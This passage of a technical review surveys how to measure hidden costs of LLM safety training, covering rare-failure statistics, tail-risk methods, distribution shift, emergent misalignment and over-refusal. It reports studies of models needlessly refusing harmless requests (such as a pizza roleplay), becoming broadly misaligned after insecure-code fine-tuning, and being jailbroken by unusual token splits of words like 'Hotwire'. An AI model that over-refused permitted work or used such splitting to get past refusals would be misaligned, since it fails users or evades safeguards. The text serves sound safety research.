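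Whether an ordinary safety benchmark is good enough depends on how rare the failure is. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, defends such benchmarks for common harms because 299 clean answers are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1%. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 clean answers, far more than the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests.

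A test that finds no harmful answers is even weaker evidence that a rare failure has become rarer. Suppose a model's harm rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, and both seem equally likely before testing. After 520 harmless answers, the higher rate still has a 44% probability. It would take about 4,600 harmless answers to make the lower rate ten times as likely as the higher one.

All these figures assume independent prompts, so 500 rewordings of ten requests would rule out much less than 500 different requests.

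Kaur also shows that a test that is better at distinguishing safe models from unsafe ones can provide more evidence than a longer test. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one, a single failed attempt is as informative as about 4,400 clean answers in the example with rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. An attack that succeeds equally often against both models provides no information, however high its success rate.

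### Llama 2 and the amount of safety data

Meta's *Llama 2* report (2023) describes an early experiment that measured both averages and tails. Meta kept about 900,000 helpfulness samples fixed and trained six versions of the model with 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of about 100,000 safety samples. The version without safety data is a fairly good control, although it was trained on less data in total. The report presents the experiment as part of the RLHF stage but cites its supervised fine-tuning procedure for the training recipe, so it's unclear which kind of training produced the result.

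Reward models scored the answers for helpfulness and safety. As the safety data grew, average safety improved and, as Meta intended, the lowest safety scores gradually disappeared. Average helpfulness stayed the same.

However, needless refusals became more common. They rose from one to eight (0.006% to 0.05%) on the ordinary helpfulness prompts, which implies a test of about 16,000 prompts. They rose from 15% to 27% on 210 harmless prompts that looked dangerous.

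One of the refused prompts came from the ordinary set. In it, the user asked the model to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza, including that pineapple on it is "an abomination", and then invited her out for a slice after work. The first five versions accepted, and their answers scored between 0.81 and 0.92 for helpfulness. The version with all the safety data scored 0.04. It declined, objected to the word "abomination" and called the subject unsuitable for a professional setting.

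If seven more answers to 16,000 prompts were needless refusals, each scoring 0.8 points lower, average helpfulness would fall by only 0.00035 points, too little to see on a plot. At the same rate, ten million similar requests would produce about 4,400 more needless refusals, with a 95% interval from roughly 700 to 8,000.

Eight refusals are limited evidence, because a split at least as uneven as eight to one would occur about 4% of the time even if the safety data had no effect. Chance is a less likely explanation for the rise on borderline prompts, which is about three standard errors. The classifier Meta used counted only refusals, so it would have missed vague or strange answers.

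Meta also compared two checkpoints from RLHF, one trained with adversarial prompts and one without. It plotted the helpfulness scores of their answers against each other, saw no cluster of answers that had become worse, and concluded that safety training did not notably reduce helpfulness when there was enough helpfulness data. This was a better check than comparing averages, but a few worse answers among thousands would not form a visible cluster.

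### Limiting the average or limiting the tail

Safety training can also leave rare harmful answers. Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues' method, limits only the average cost. Peng, Guo and colleagues call this problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024). Suppose that positive costs are unsafe and the average must not exceed zero. If two answers have costs of −10 and 5, their average cost is −2.5, which satisfies the limit even though the second answer is unsafe.

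Their method, RePO, replaces every negative cost with zero. The two costs become 0 and 5, so the very safe answer can no longer offset the unsafe one. Training then penalizes only the unsafe answers, and making a safe answer more cautious doesn't lower its cost.

In one experiment, the starting model already satisfied the average limit even though nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training with that limit did not make it safer, but training with RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers. Peng and colleagues don't claim that RePO eliminates unsafe answers, and they call finding a model that is safe on every answer "notoriously challenging (if not impossible)".

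Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, limits the tail without requiring every answer to be safe. It is the average cost of the worst share α of answers:

CVaR_α = E[ c, given that c is among the worst share α ]

Here are three imaginary models that each give ten answers:

| Model | Costs | Average | CVaR, worst 10% | CVaR, worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nine at −2, one at 9 | −0.9 | 9 | 3.5 |
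| B | Nine at −1, one at 1 | −0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| C | Ten at −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

All three meet a limit of zero on the average, and A looks the safest. If the same limit applies to the worst 10% of answers, only C passes. If it applies to the worst 20%, B also passes, because the safe answer in that group offsets the unsafe one. CVaR therefore reduces how much safe answers can offset unsafe ones, but doesn't eliminate the problem.

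*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) uses a chance constraint, which limits how often something goes wrong. If the constraint allowed 10% of answers to be unsafe, all three models would pass, and it would treat A and B alike even though A's unsafe answer is far worse.

CVaR can apply to rewards too. As *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, risk-averse RLHF maximizes the average reward of the worst share of answers rather than of all answers. If that reward measured helpfulness on ordinary requests, the method could protect against rare useless answers. But a smaller share leaves fewer answers to train on. At 0.1%, training would use only one answer from a batch of 1,000, and a failure that occurs once in a million answers will probably not appear in the batch.

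### What controlling the tail costs

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of controlling the tail of the cost distribution. Its method, RAD, sorts the new model's answers and the starting model's answers by cost, then compares the costs at each rank. During training, the weighted total of the reductions in cost must reach a set amount. The weights determine how much each rank counts. With CVaR weights, only the highest-cost ranks count.

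The constraint counts reductions in harm scores but ignores increases. With equal weights, lowering the scores of the mildest 90% of answers by 20 gives a total reduction of 18, more than the 10 required in the experiments, even if the worst 10% become much more harmful. CVaR weights confine this problem to the tail. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the chosen risk measure falls by the required amount if the score does not rise at any rank, and they expect training to nearly meet this condition.

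The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with three seeds for each version. The supervised starting model gave safe answers 55% of the time, Safe RLHF 93%, and RAD with CVaR weights 97%. With equal weights (92%) or all the emphasis near a single rank (88%), RAD did not improve on Safe RLHF.

The CVaR version made the tail safer, but it won fewer helpfulness comparisons than Safe RLHF and cut the average cost by about 8% less. A developer who looked only at averages would prefer Safe RLHF on both measures.

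The same cost model was used to guide training and to classify answers as safe, so the 97% may make the method look safer than it is. On HarmBench, with GPT-4o-mini as an independent judge, the CVaR version was less harmful than Safe RLHF on 28.6% of prompts, more harmful on 24.9% and tied on the rest. Those rates varied by about seven percentage points between seeds, so the comparison shows no clear difference.

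More certainty about the average cost doesn't solve the problem either. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains against a pessimistic estimate of the average cost, then tests whether the finished model meets the cost limit with high confidence. This guards against a lucky sample of prompts, but model A could still pass the test with enough data.

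### Asking the same question many times

Most evaluations sample one answer to each prompt, although a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, took 313 harmful requests and sampled 10,000 answers to each from five models. The table gives the share of requests that produced a harmful answer:

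| Model | One answer, choosing the likeliest word each time | At least once in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Repeated sampling can also change which model looks safer. The larger Llama model gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen at first, but to more after 1,000 samples per request. A comparison between a safety-trained model and its control could reverse in the same way.

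With so many samples, even a very accurate judge can distort the results. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, 63% of requests that received only safe answers would appear to have produced at least one harmful answer. The judge's false-flag rate on Olmo's answers must have been lower, since only 17.9% of the requests produced a flag, but false flags could still account for some of the rarest cases.

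Sampling 10,000 answers per prompt is expensive. Importance sampling reduces the number by drawing answers from a distribution in which failures are more common. Each failure then counts in proportion to how likely the tested model is to produce it:

weight = probability under the tested model / probability under the sampling distribution

Angell and colleagues matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also used the method to estimate rates of hallucination (inventing facts) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), so it isn't limited to harmful requests.

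### Forecasting failures that a test has not seen

Some failures depend on unusual prompts, which a small test may not include. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set would be to produce the unwanted behaviour. They measure this probability for each test prompt, then fit a curve to the ten highest values and extend it to the larger set.

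Let Q(n) be the probability that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. The method assumes that, for large n,

−log Q(n) = C · n^(−k)

where C and k are constants estimated from the test. Each tenfold increase in n therefore multiplies −log Q(n) by the same factor. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a failure probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. The factor is then two thirds, and the forecast continues as follows:

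| Rarity of the prompt | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| One in 100 | 0.1% (measured) |
| One in 1,000 | 1% (measured) |
| One in 10,000 | 4.6% (forecast) |
| One in 100,000 | 12.9% (forecast) |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes and models, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of only the most extreme ones.

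Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because it can be calculated from the model's word probabilities without sampling. A smaller experiment used a keyword search to count harmful answers in any wording, and the forecasts were still fairly accurate.

Even if no single prompt is very dangerous, small probabilities add up. The chance of at least one failure over n requests is

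1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If every request has a failure probability of 0.01%, this chance is 63% after 10,000 requests.

A factor of ten is a wide margin for a developer who wants to know whether a safety objective doubled a failure rate. The forecasts can also vary with the choice of test prompts, and the experiments covered deployments at most a thousand times as large as the test. Jones and colleagues assumed that later requests would come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which may well not hold when attackers adapt to the model.

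### Measuring a capability tail

There is little direct evidence that a safety objective has made rare capability failures more common. The closest evidence comes from Llama 2, where refusals on ordinary prompts rose by only seven. The newer studies of rare outputs mostly concern harmful behaviour, and neither Angell and colleagues nor Jones and colleagues compared a safety-trained model with a matched control.

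A direct test would give both models the same ordinary prompts and count severe failures, such as a needless refusal, incoherent text or an answer to a different question. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a failure rate has doubled from p to 2p, at the usual 5% level, each model must answer about 24/p prompts:

| Failure rate in the control | Rate after safety training | Prompts per model |
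|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 235,000 |

An automatic judge could score both models' answers, and people could read only the pairs in which the safety-trained model scored much lower or much higher, plus a random sample of the rest to see what the judge had missed. Reading only the pairs in which it scored much lower would count new failures but not the ones that safety training had removed. People also need to check the low scores because they aren't always deserved. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that standard tests can mark down a model for asking a necessary question instead of guessing what the user meant.

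As with average scores, the developer should also repeat both training runs with new seeds, because testing more prompts doesn't measure how much the tail varies between runs.

Counting failures directly is impractical for most researchers when the failures are rarer than about one in 10,000. They could instead estimate each prompt's failure probability by importance sampling, apply the forecasting method to both the safety-trained model and its control, and check the forecasts on a larger set of prompts. This could reveal a tenfold increase in risk on the worst prompts, but probably not a doubling, and only for the kinds of request in the sample.

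## Costs on inputs unlike the training data

Distribution shift, a change in the kind of requests a model receives, can expose two hidden costs of a safety objective. Safety may not carry over to the new requests. A model trained to refuse the flatmate request in English may answer it in Thai, or may refuse in words while looking up the answer with a search tool. Capability may also fall on inputs that the training method did not protect, such as those unlike the common-sense, mathematics and code examples used to build NSPO's projection.

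### How equal scores can hide different models

Training fixes a model's behaviour only where there is data. The earlier toy model refused a request when a score passed 0.5. Suppose that the score now depends on two features:

score = a × (alarming wording) + b × (harmful content)

In the training data, every harmful request has a wording value of 2 and a content value of 1, and should score 1. Every harmless request has 0 for both and should score 0. Any a and b with 2a + b = 1 fit this data perfectly, so no test made of similar requests can tell them apart. New requests can:

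| Parameters | Harmful request in plain wording | Harmless request in alarming wording |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0, b = 1 | 1.0 (refuses) | 0.0 (answers) |
| a = 0.4, b = 0.2 | 0.2 (answers) | 0.8 (refuses) |
| a = 0.5, b = 0 | 0.0 (answers) | 1.0 (refuses) |

Gradient descent from a = b = 0 ends at the solution in the second row. This happens because the wording feature is twice as large, so each step moves a twice as far as b. The trained model gets every familiar request right but both new ones wrong.

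Real language models have far more parameters than their training examples can determine. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared models pretrained from different random seeds and found that their predictions converged faster and more reliably on frequent words than on infrequent ones. Even infrequent words occur in the training data, so the models may differ more on inputs that don't.

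### A curriculum for DPO

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested whether the order of preference pairs affects how well DPO safety training generalizes. They started from three open models that other developers had modified to remove refusals. They took training pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and an Anthropic dataset, then used an automatic judge to keep only those with a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one. This left 10,931 of 92,840 pairs. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82% of the preferred answers were judged unsafe, because the labels mark only which of two answers is safer, and both may be harmful. This may be why DPO on that dataset's safety labels failed to make Qwen2.5-7B safer in Niu and colleagues' experiment.

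The curriculum has four steps:

1. The starting model answers each prompt, and a text encoder measures how much closer its answer is to the preferred answer than to the rejected one. The closer it is, the easier the pair.
2. The pairs are sorted from easy to hard and split into three stages.
3. Each stage begins with its easiest pairs and gradually admits harder ones.
4. After each stage, the current model replaces the reference model π_ref in the DPO loss.

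Standard DPO used the same pairs in random order with one fixed reference. Kumar and colleagues also tested parts of the curriculum separately. On Qwen3-8B, the averages over three training seeds were:

| Training | Familiar pairs ranked correctly | Harmful answers on three unfamiliar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 86.1% | 38.1% |
| Fixed easy-to-hard order | 86.3% | 34.5% |
| Gradually admitting harder pairs, one stage | 86.0% | 18.8% |
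| Three stages, random order within each | 89.2% | 34.1% |
| Full curriculum | 88.8% | 13.3% |

Standard DPO and the one-stage version that gradually adds harder pairs are indistinguishable on preference pairs like those in the training data, but one of them gives harmful answers to new prompts twice as often as the other. The version that scores best on the familiar pairs is among the less safe versions.

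Across all three models, the full curriculum cut harmful answers on the unfamiliar benchmarks from 23.5% to 9.9%. The prompts were unfamiliar in that a simple classifier could tell them from the training prompts almost perfectly. Kumar and colleagues emphasise that the gain was largest on kinds of harm that were rare in training, where harmful answers fell from 29.7% to 7.5%. But harmful answers on the common kinds fell from 16.5% to 4.4%, which is also a reduction of about three quarters, so the curriculum seems to have helped with both to a similar degree in proportion.

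It also lowered MMLU scores on every model:

| Model | Fall in harmful answers | MMLU, standard DPO | MMLU, curriculum | HellaSwag, standard DPO | HellaSwag, curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 8.2 points | 59.9% | 57.9% | 59.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.8 points | 71.0% | 70.1% | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 7.7 points | 62.9% | 59.9% | 70.1% | 70.3% |

MMLU scores fell by 0.9 to 3.0 points, much more than they varied between seeds. Refusals of harmless requests stayed below 2% with both methods.

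A developer who chose between the two methods by MMLU score would pick standard DPO and get the less safe model. Standard DPO may have kept its higher score by changing the model less. Replacing the reference lets a model move further from its starting point, because the DPO loss measures change only from the latest reference. With the curriculum, the gap in log-probability between safe and unsafe answers was about 2.5 times as large as under standard DPO. Yi's answers also got slightly worse when each stage ran for five passes through the data, so Kumar and colleagues used four.

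However, larger safety gains did not come with larger MMLU losses across the three models. Qwen gained the most safety and lost the least on MMLU, while Yi gained the least and lost the most. The most informative missing result is the MMLU score of the one-stage version that gradually admits harder pairs, which kept a fixed reference and still achieved 9.7 points of the 13.6-point safety gain. If it matched standard DPO on MMLU, most of the safety gain would be available without the loss. Another good test would be to train standard DPO for longer, or with a weaker penalty, until it was as safe as the curriculum version, and then compare their MMLU scores. The study also gives no MMLU scores for the starting models, so standard DPO may have lowered MMLU too.

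### Changes of language

Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, ran one of the few language experiments with a matched control. They fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-8B-Base on the same 60,000 multilingual instructions. One copy also received 20,000 English safety examples, and the control received 20,000 further multilingual instructions with no safety content. An automatic judge then compared the two models' answers to harmless prompts that look sensitive. It preferred the control's answer this often:

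| Language | Control preferred |
|---|---|
| English | 57.9% |
| Vietnamese | 43.8% |
| Chinese | 41.5% |
| Arabic | 41.4% |
| Thai | 39.5% |

The English safety data reduced helpfulness most in English, probably because it had less effect of any kind in the other languages. If so, speakers of those languages would also get less protection. A figure near 40% doesn't necessarily mean a net loss, because the judge could call a tie and these figures don't show how often it preferred the safety-trained model.

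The paper's main conclusion, however, is that safety training reduces helpfulness more for speakers of languages other than English. Yoon and colleagues based this on larger released models, which they compared with copies whose weights had been edited to remove refusals. The conclusion holds for most languages in three model families, but in the fourth, Qwen3, English again had the largest loss. Released models have had safety training in several languages, which may explain the difference. Much of the loss also came from answers that complied but were less informative, which a count of refusals would not include.

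Other evidence suggests that safety learned in English transfers poorly to languages with little training text. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that prompts in these languages were only weakly connected to the internal representations that models use for safety in English. This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that the weak connection causes unsafe answers. Training can improve this transfer. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) trained on four languages, tested on ten, and reports stable safety in the six not used in training.

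### Long documents and tools

A request can also be unfamiliar because it is buried in a long document. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) compared a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model with two safety-trained versions of it. Both versions always responded safely when the text stated the harmful request outright, but they were less reliable when they had to infer the harmful aim from fragments scattered through the text. Safety training also raised refusals of harmless requests on XSTest from 1.6% to 41.2% in one version and 36.4% in the other.

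Input length alone can change how often a model refuses. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) padded several agents' tasks with 1,000 to 200,000 tokens of other text, and some models refused more while others refused less. Harm-detection classifiers more consistently do worse on longer inputs. In *LongGuard* (2026), the share of unsafe texts they caught fell by an average of 50 percentage points as the input grew from about 250 to 32,000 tokens, mainly because harmless text diluted the harmful part. Such classifiers are separate from the assistant, but developers also use them as safety rewards. A reward with this weakness could teach an assistant that harmful answers are acceptable in long conversations.

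Tool use is another shift from the training data, because most refusal training teaches a model what to write rather than which actions to take. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found that models which refused 44–76% of harmful chat requests often failed to refuse the same requests when the task called for a tool. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven open models a web address and a tool for fetching the page. When a model fetched a page for a harmful request, it also wrote a refusal in the same turn in a third of cases.

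They then fine-tuned each model on 80 written refusals and 80 ordinary answers, none of which involved a tool. In three models, harmful tool calls fell by 20, 55 and 62 points, and these models still fetched the page for at least 95% of harmless requests. So refusal training in text can carry over to actions. But the training made the other four models worse at harmless tool use. One fetched the page for only 81% of harmless requests, down from 100%. Another produced the same tool-call tokens over and over, and two stopped using the tool for harmless requests.

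A developer who tested only written answers would have missed all of this damage. It is less certain that the refusals caused it. Nawal and colleagues used one seed and did not train a control on ordinary answers alone, and any fine-tuning on 160 examples without tools might teach a small model to stop using tools.

Safety training in an agentic setting may be more durable. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trained agents for safety in simulated tasks and then for helpfulness, and 84% of the safety gain remained after the second stage.

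### Narrow training with broad effects

In the cases so far, the training data did not determine how the model behaves on other inputs. In emergent misalignment, narrow training data changes that behaviour in a consistent and harmful way. Betley and colleagues discovered this when they fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code and it began praising dictators and recommending crimes in answers unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

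Whether training on insecure code makes a model misaligned depends heavily on the model and even on the random seed. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained open models on insecure code with two seeds each. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became clearly misaligned with both seeds, three other models with only one, and at least six with neither.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) tried to prevent emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by restricting what fine-tuning could change. The hypothesis is that training on bad advice in one field makes the model adopt a reckless persona, which then appears in every field. Nadaf found a small set of weight directions shared by the updates of three models that narrow training had already misaligned. Nadaf then ran a new narrow fine-tune that could not change those directions,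 and a control that could not change an equal number of random directions.

The main measure was a margin on prompts unrelated to the training data:

margin = average log-probability of a misaligned answer − average log-probability of an aligned one

A similar margin, on other prompts, measured how well the model could portray a capable villain when asked to. The results were:

| Directions blocked | Change in misalignment margin | Villain margin |
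|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.31 |
| Persona directions | −0.541 | 3.50 |
| Random directions | −0.149 | 9.56 |

Blocking random directions also lowered the misalignment margin, so about a quarter of the benefit came from restricting training at all, whichever directions were blocked. But the damage to the villain margin appeared only when Nadaf blocked the persona directions. A novelist trying to write a convincing villain would notice this damage, but it probably wouldn't show up on an ordinary benchmark.

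The benefit is also statistically weak. Its p-value is 0.033 if every prompt counts separately and 0.052 if related prompts count as one, as Nadaf counts them elsewhere. When a judge scored the models' own answers, misalignment fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%, a drop smaller than the sampling error.

A stronger intervention removed persona directions from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left them at 27.5%. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, and its score for this behaviour fell from 0.902 to zero. Nadaf therefore writes that the intervention "is not behavioral surgery" and declines to call either result a net gain. Each may have removed the model's ability to represent a bad character, and Nadaf did not run general capability tests on the model with the stronger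 intervention, which could have shown whether this happened. The random directions were also a weak control, since Nadaf did not check that the model used them as heavily as the persona directions.

Kolář (2026), in *Emergent Alignment*, reports a more favourable result from adding a safety loss instead of blocking directions:

L(θ) = L_SFT(θ) + 0.1 · L_DPO(θ)

The first term is supervised fine-tuning on the narrow task, here code hacking. The second term uses preference pairs. A frozen copy of the model classifies the model's own answers as ethical or unethical, and each unethical answer is paired, as the rejected response, with a preferred ethical alternative. In terms of the toy model, these pairs supply data about behaviour that the narrow task didn't determine.

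Over five runs of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the average alignment score was 91 out of 100 with the combined loss and 85 with supervised fine-tuning alone. Accuracy on the code-hacking task was almost identical, and training took about 3% longer with the combined loss. Supervised fine-tuning alone is close to a matched control, so this is fair evidence that the DPO safety term did not interfere with the task.

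The evidence that it prevented emergent misalignment is weaker. Kolář notes that the judge gave scores of 85 or 90 to answers it merely disagreed with, so a model averaging 85 may hardly have been misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein found no significant misalignment in the instruction-tuned Qwen3 model of the same size. The alignment test had only 24 questions, and there were no tests of general capability. If the preference pairs came from those same questions, the gain would not be evidence of generalization.

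### Held-out tests for safety training

A better design reserves a test that differs from the training data in a known way. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, built one for ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking. AI agents proposed ways to train small open models and saw their scores on three to five safety benchmarks per failure. They never saw the scores on a further benchmark, which tested the same failure under one or more of these shifts:

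| Shift | Example |
|---|---|
| Scenario | For power seeking, text-adventure games that the agents' benchmarks did not include |
| Domain | For hallucination, checking summaries from a different dataset |
| Format | For obeying instructions hidden in data, tasks in which the model uses tools |

The held-out test has to involve the same cause of failure as the training data. Lying under pressure and lying because a user said to may need different remedies, so a method that fixes only the first hasn't necessarily failed to generalize.

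For all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In further tests, another AI model generated new scenarios and held multi-turn conversations with the trained models, which behaved better on almost every failure.

This generalization depended on using several benchmarks. When the agents worked on hidden instructions using only one benchmark, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score on that benchmark. It closed only 2.0% of the gap on one related benchmark and widened it by 11.9% on another. A single benchmark can also reward needless refusal. In a separate experiment on harmful requests, methods that failed a check for over-refusal closed 80.1% of the gap on HarmBench, compared with 28.6% for methods that passed.

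The main harm was to instruction following. The best methods left MMLU scores the same or higher for eight of the ten failures, but IFEval scores fell for all ten, and by 9.5 to 12.0 points for five of them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner kept these methods because their check rejected a method only if its 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the untrained model's, which takes a drop of about 11 to 13 points with 200 prompts. The threshold for an ordinary test of the difference is lower by a factor of about √2, or roughly 8 to 9 points, so all five of the larger drops are statistically significant.

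Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that the check can only rule out a collapse. They also had no matched control, so the drops could come from fine-tuning in general.

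## Costs in abilities and behaviour left out of the tests

In the experiments by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge, held steady or rose for eight of the ten failures, while instruction following got worse for all ten. A developer who tested only knowledge would have reported no decline for those eight. A good score in knowledge, mathematics or programming is weak evidence of ability in the other two, and none of these tests measures how a model treats its users.

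Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, fine-tuned three small open models to resist an attack that changes only the tokens. Software normally splits a text into tokens in one standard way. An attacker who controls the tokens can split "Hotwire" into "H", "ot", "w" and "ire", and a model that refuses the standard version may then answer. Two of the training methods they tested had these effects, in percentage points with 95% intervals:

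| Model and method | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, trained on random splits of prompts and answers | +0.4 ± 0.9 | −53.9 ± 2.9 | −39.7 ± 4.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained to read unusual splits as it reads standard ones | −29.3 ± 1.0 | −2.4 ± 2.3 | −18.9 ± 4.4 |

Gemma lost most of its ability in school mathematics, which its MMLU score did not reflect. Llama kept its mathematical ability, but its MMLU score fell to 28.2%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

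### Over-refusal

An assistant over-refuses when it turns down a harmless request, such as the one about storing cleaning products. The evidence for over-refusal is stronger than for any other side effect the usual benchmarks leave out, because researchers have measured it directly and sometimes against a control.

XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues built by hand, has 250 safe prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). It also has 200 unsafe prompts with similar wording, to catch models that answer everything. For OR-Bench, Cui and colleagues used language models to rewrite harmful requests into about 80,000 harmless ones that still look suspicious. The benchmark also includes a harder set of about 1,000 prompts, and 600 prompts that are truly harmful. Over-refusal is often uncommon, so detecting differences between models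 takes many prompts. Telling a refusal rate of 6% from one of 8% takes about 2,500 safe prompts per model, ten times as many as XSTest has.

Wolf and colleagues ran a clean test of where over-refusal comes from. They trained OLMo 2 7B to give the same answers to unusually split prompts as the original model gives to standard ones, and varied only the kind of prompt:

| Training prompts | Ordinary instructions refused | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
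|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.0 ± 2.9% | 6.5 ± 2.4% |
| Harmless only | 2.5 ± 2.0% | 4.5 ± 1.7% |
| Mixed, about 28% harmful | 2.8 ± 2.1% | 9.7 ± 2.7% |
| Harmful only | 46.5 ± 6.5% | 61.4 ± 4.0% |

The last version was trained almost entirely on its own refusals, and it then refused nearly half of ordinary instructions. Adding harmless prompts to the training data prevented this. The mixed version refused 6.8% of the safe XSTest prompts, averaged over three training seeds, which is about the same as the original model.

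The study also has a control for the benchmark losses. One version of OLMo learned to reproduce the original model's answers to standard prompts only, and another used the same loss but added the unusual splits:

| Training | Attack success | Safe XSTest prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 6.5% | 59.7% | 82.3% | 68.2% |
| Standard splits only (control) | 32.5% | 10.2% | −2.0 ± 0.6 | −4.2 ± 2.0 | −6.7 ± 3.7 |
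| Unusual splits added | 3.0% | 8.5% | −0.6 ± 0.5 | −6.4 ± 2.2 | −5.9 ± 3.9 |

The safer version scored 6.4 points lower than the original model in mathematics. Most of that loss probably came from fine-tuning itself, because the control lost 4.2 points without becoming much safer. The safer version did slightly better than the control on the other two benchmarks and refused slightly fewer safe prompts.

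The other two models, Llama and Gemma, behaved differently. Every fine-tuned version of Llama refused between 11% and 27% of the safe XSTest prompts, compared with 6% before fine-tuning. The published Llama results include no control trained on standard splits, so fine-tuning in general may again be responsible. On Gemma, over-refusal rose only with the method that also split the answers at random. One of the other Gemma versions refused 3% of the safe prompts, but 29% of its answers to them were broken text, such as a single repeated token.

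Wolf and colleagues counted refusals by searching the start of each answer for stock phrases. In one check, the search missed between 7% and 30.5% of refusals, depending on the model, and it missed the largest share in models with the fewest reported refusals. With such errors, reported rates of 7% and 10% could both come from true rates of 10% or 11%. The errors could therefore account for the small differences between the OLMo versions, but the jump to 61% is far too large for them to explain.

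Over-refusal can also fall after safety training, though not always for a good reason. Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026), in *PSYCHOSAFE*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 7,000 supportive refusals of requests involving suicide, sexual crimes, drugs, weapons and violence. They also tried putting the same guidance in a system prompt, without any training. The last column gives the gap between the two refusal rates, which is larger for a model that is better at telling the two kinds of request apart:

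| Version | Safe XSTest prompts refused | Unsafe XSTest prompts refused | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 13.2% | 59.0% | 45.8 |
| Original model with the system prompt | 24.0% | 78.5% | 54.5 |
| Fine-tuned model | 3.6% | 17.0% | 13.4 |

The fine-tuned model complied with none of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, but on XSTest it refused fewer of both the safe and the unsafe prompts. The results on the safe prompts alone would have looked like an improvement. Its MMLU score also fell from 84.4% to 80.2%, but without a control, the cause is unclear.

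A model can answer an unsafe prompt safely, so a low refusal rate on such prompts doesn't prove that the answers were harmful. Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured refusals and harm separately in models fine-tuned on general instructions, and found that the models complied more often than they gave harmful answers. In the smallest model, harmful answers became rarer as compliance rose.

The type of training doesn't determine whether over-refusal rises. It rose with safety rewards in SAVeR² and with more safety data in Llama 2. Kumar and colleagues kept it below 2% with DPO, but they started from models whose refusals had already been removed, so there was little caution for training to exaggerate.

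### Calibration and diversity

A calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. Accuracy benchmarks can't detect a loss of calibration, because they score only the model's top answer. If the model's confidence in the correct answer to a multiple-choice question drops from 95% to 40%, with 20% on each of the other three options, its score stays the same.

Researchers usually sort answers into groups by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

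ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy in the group − average confidence in the group|

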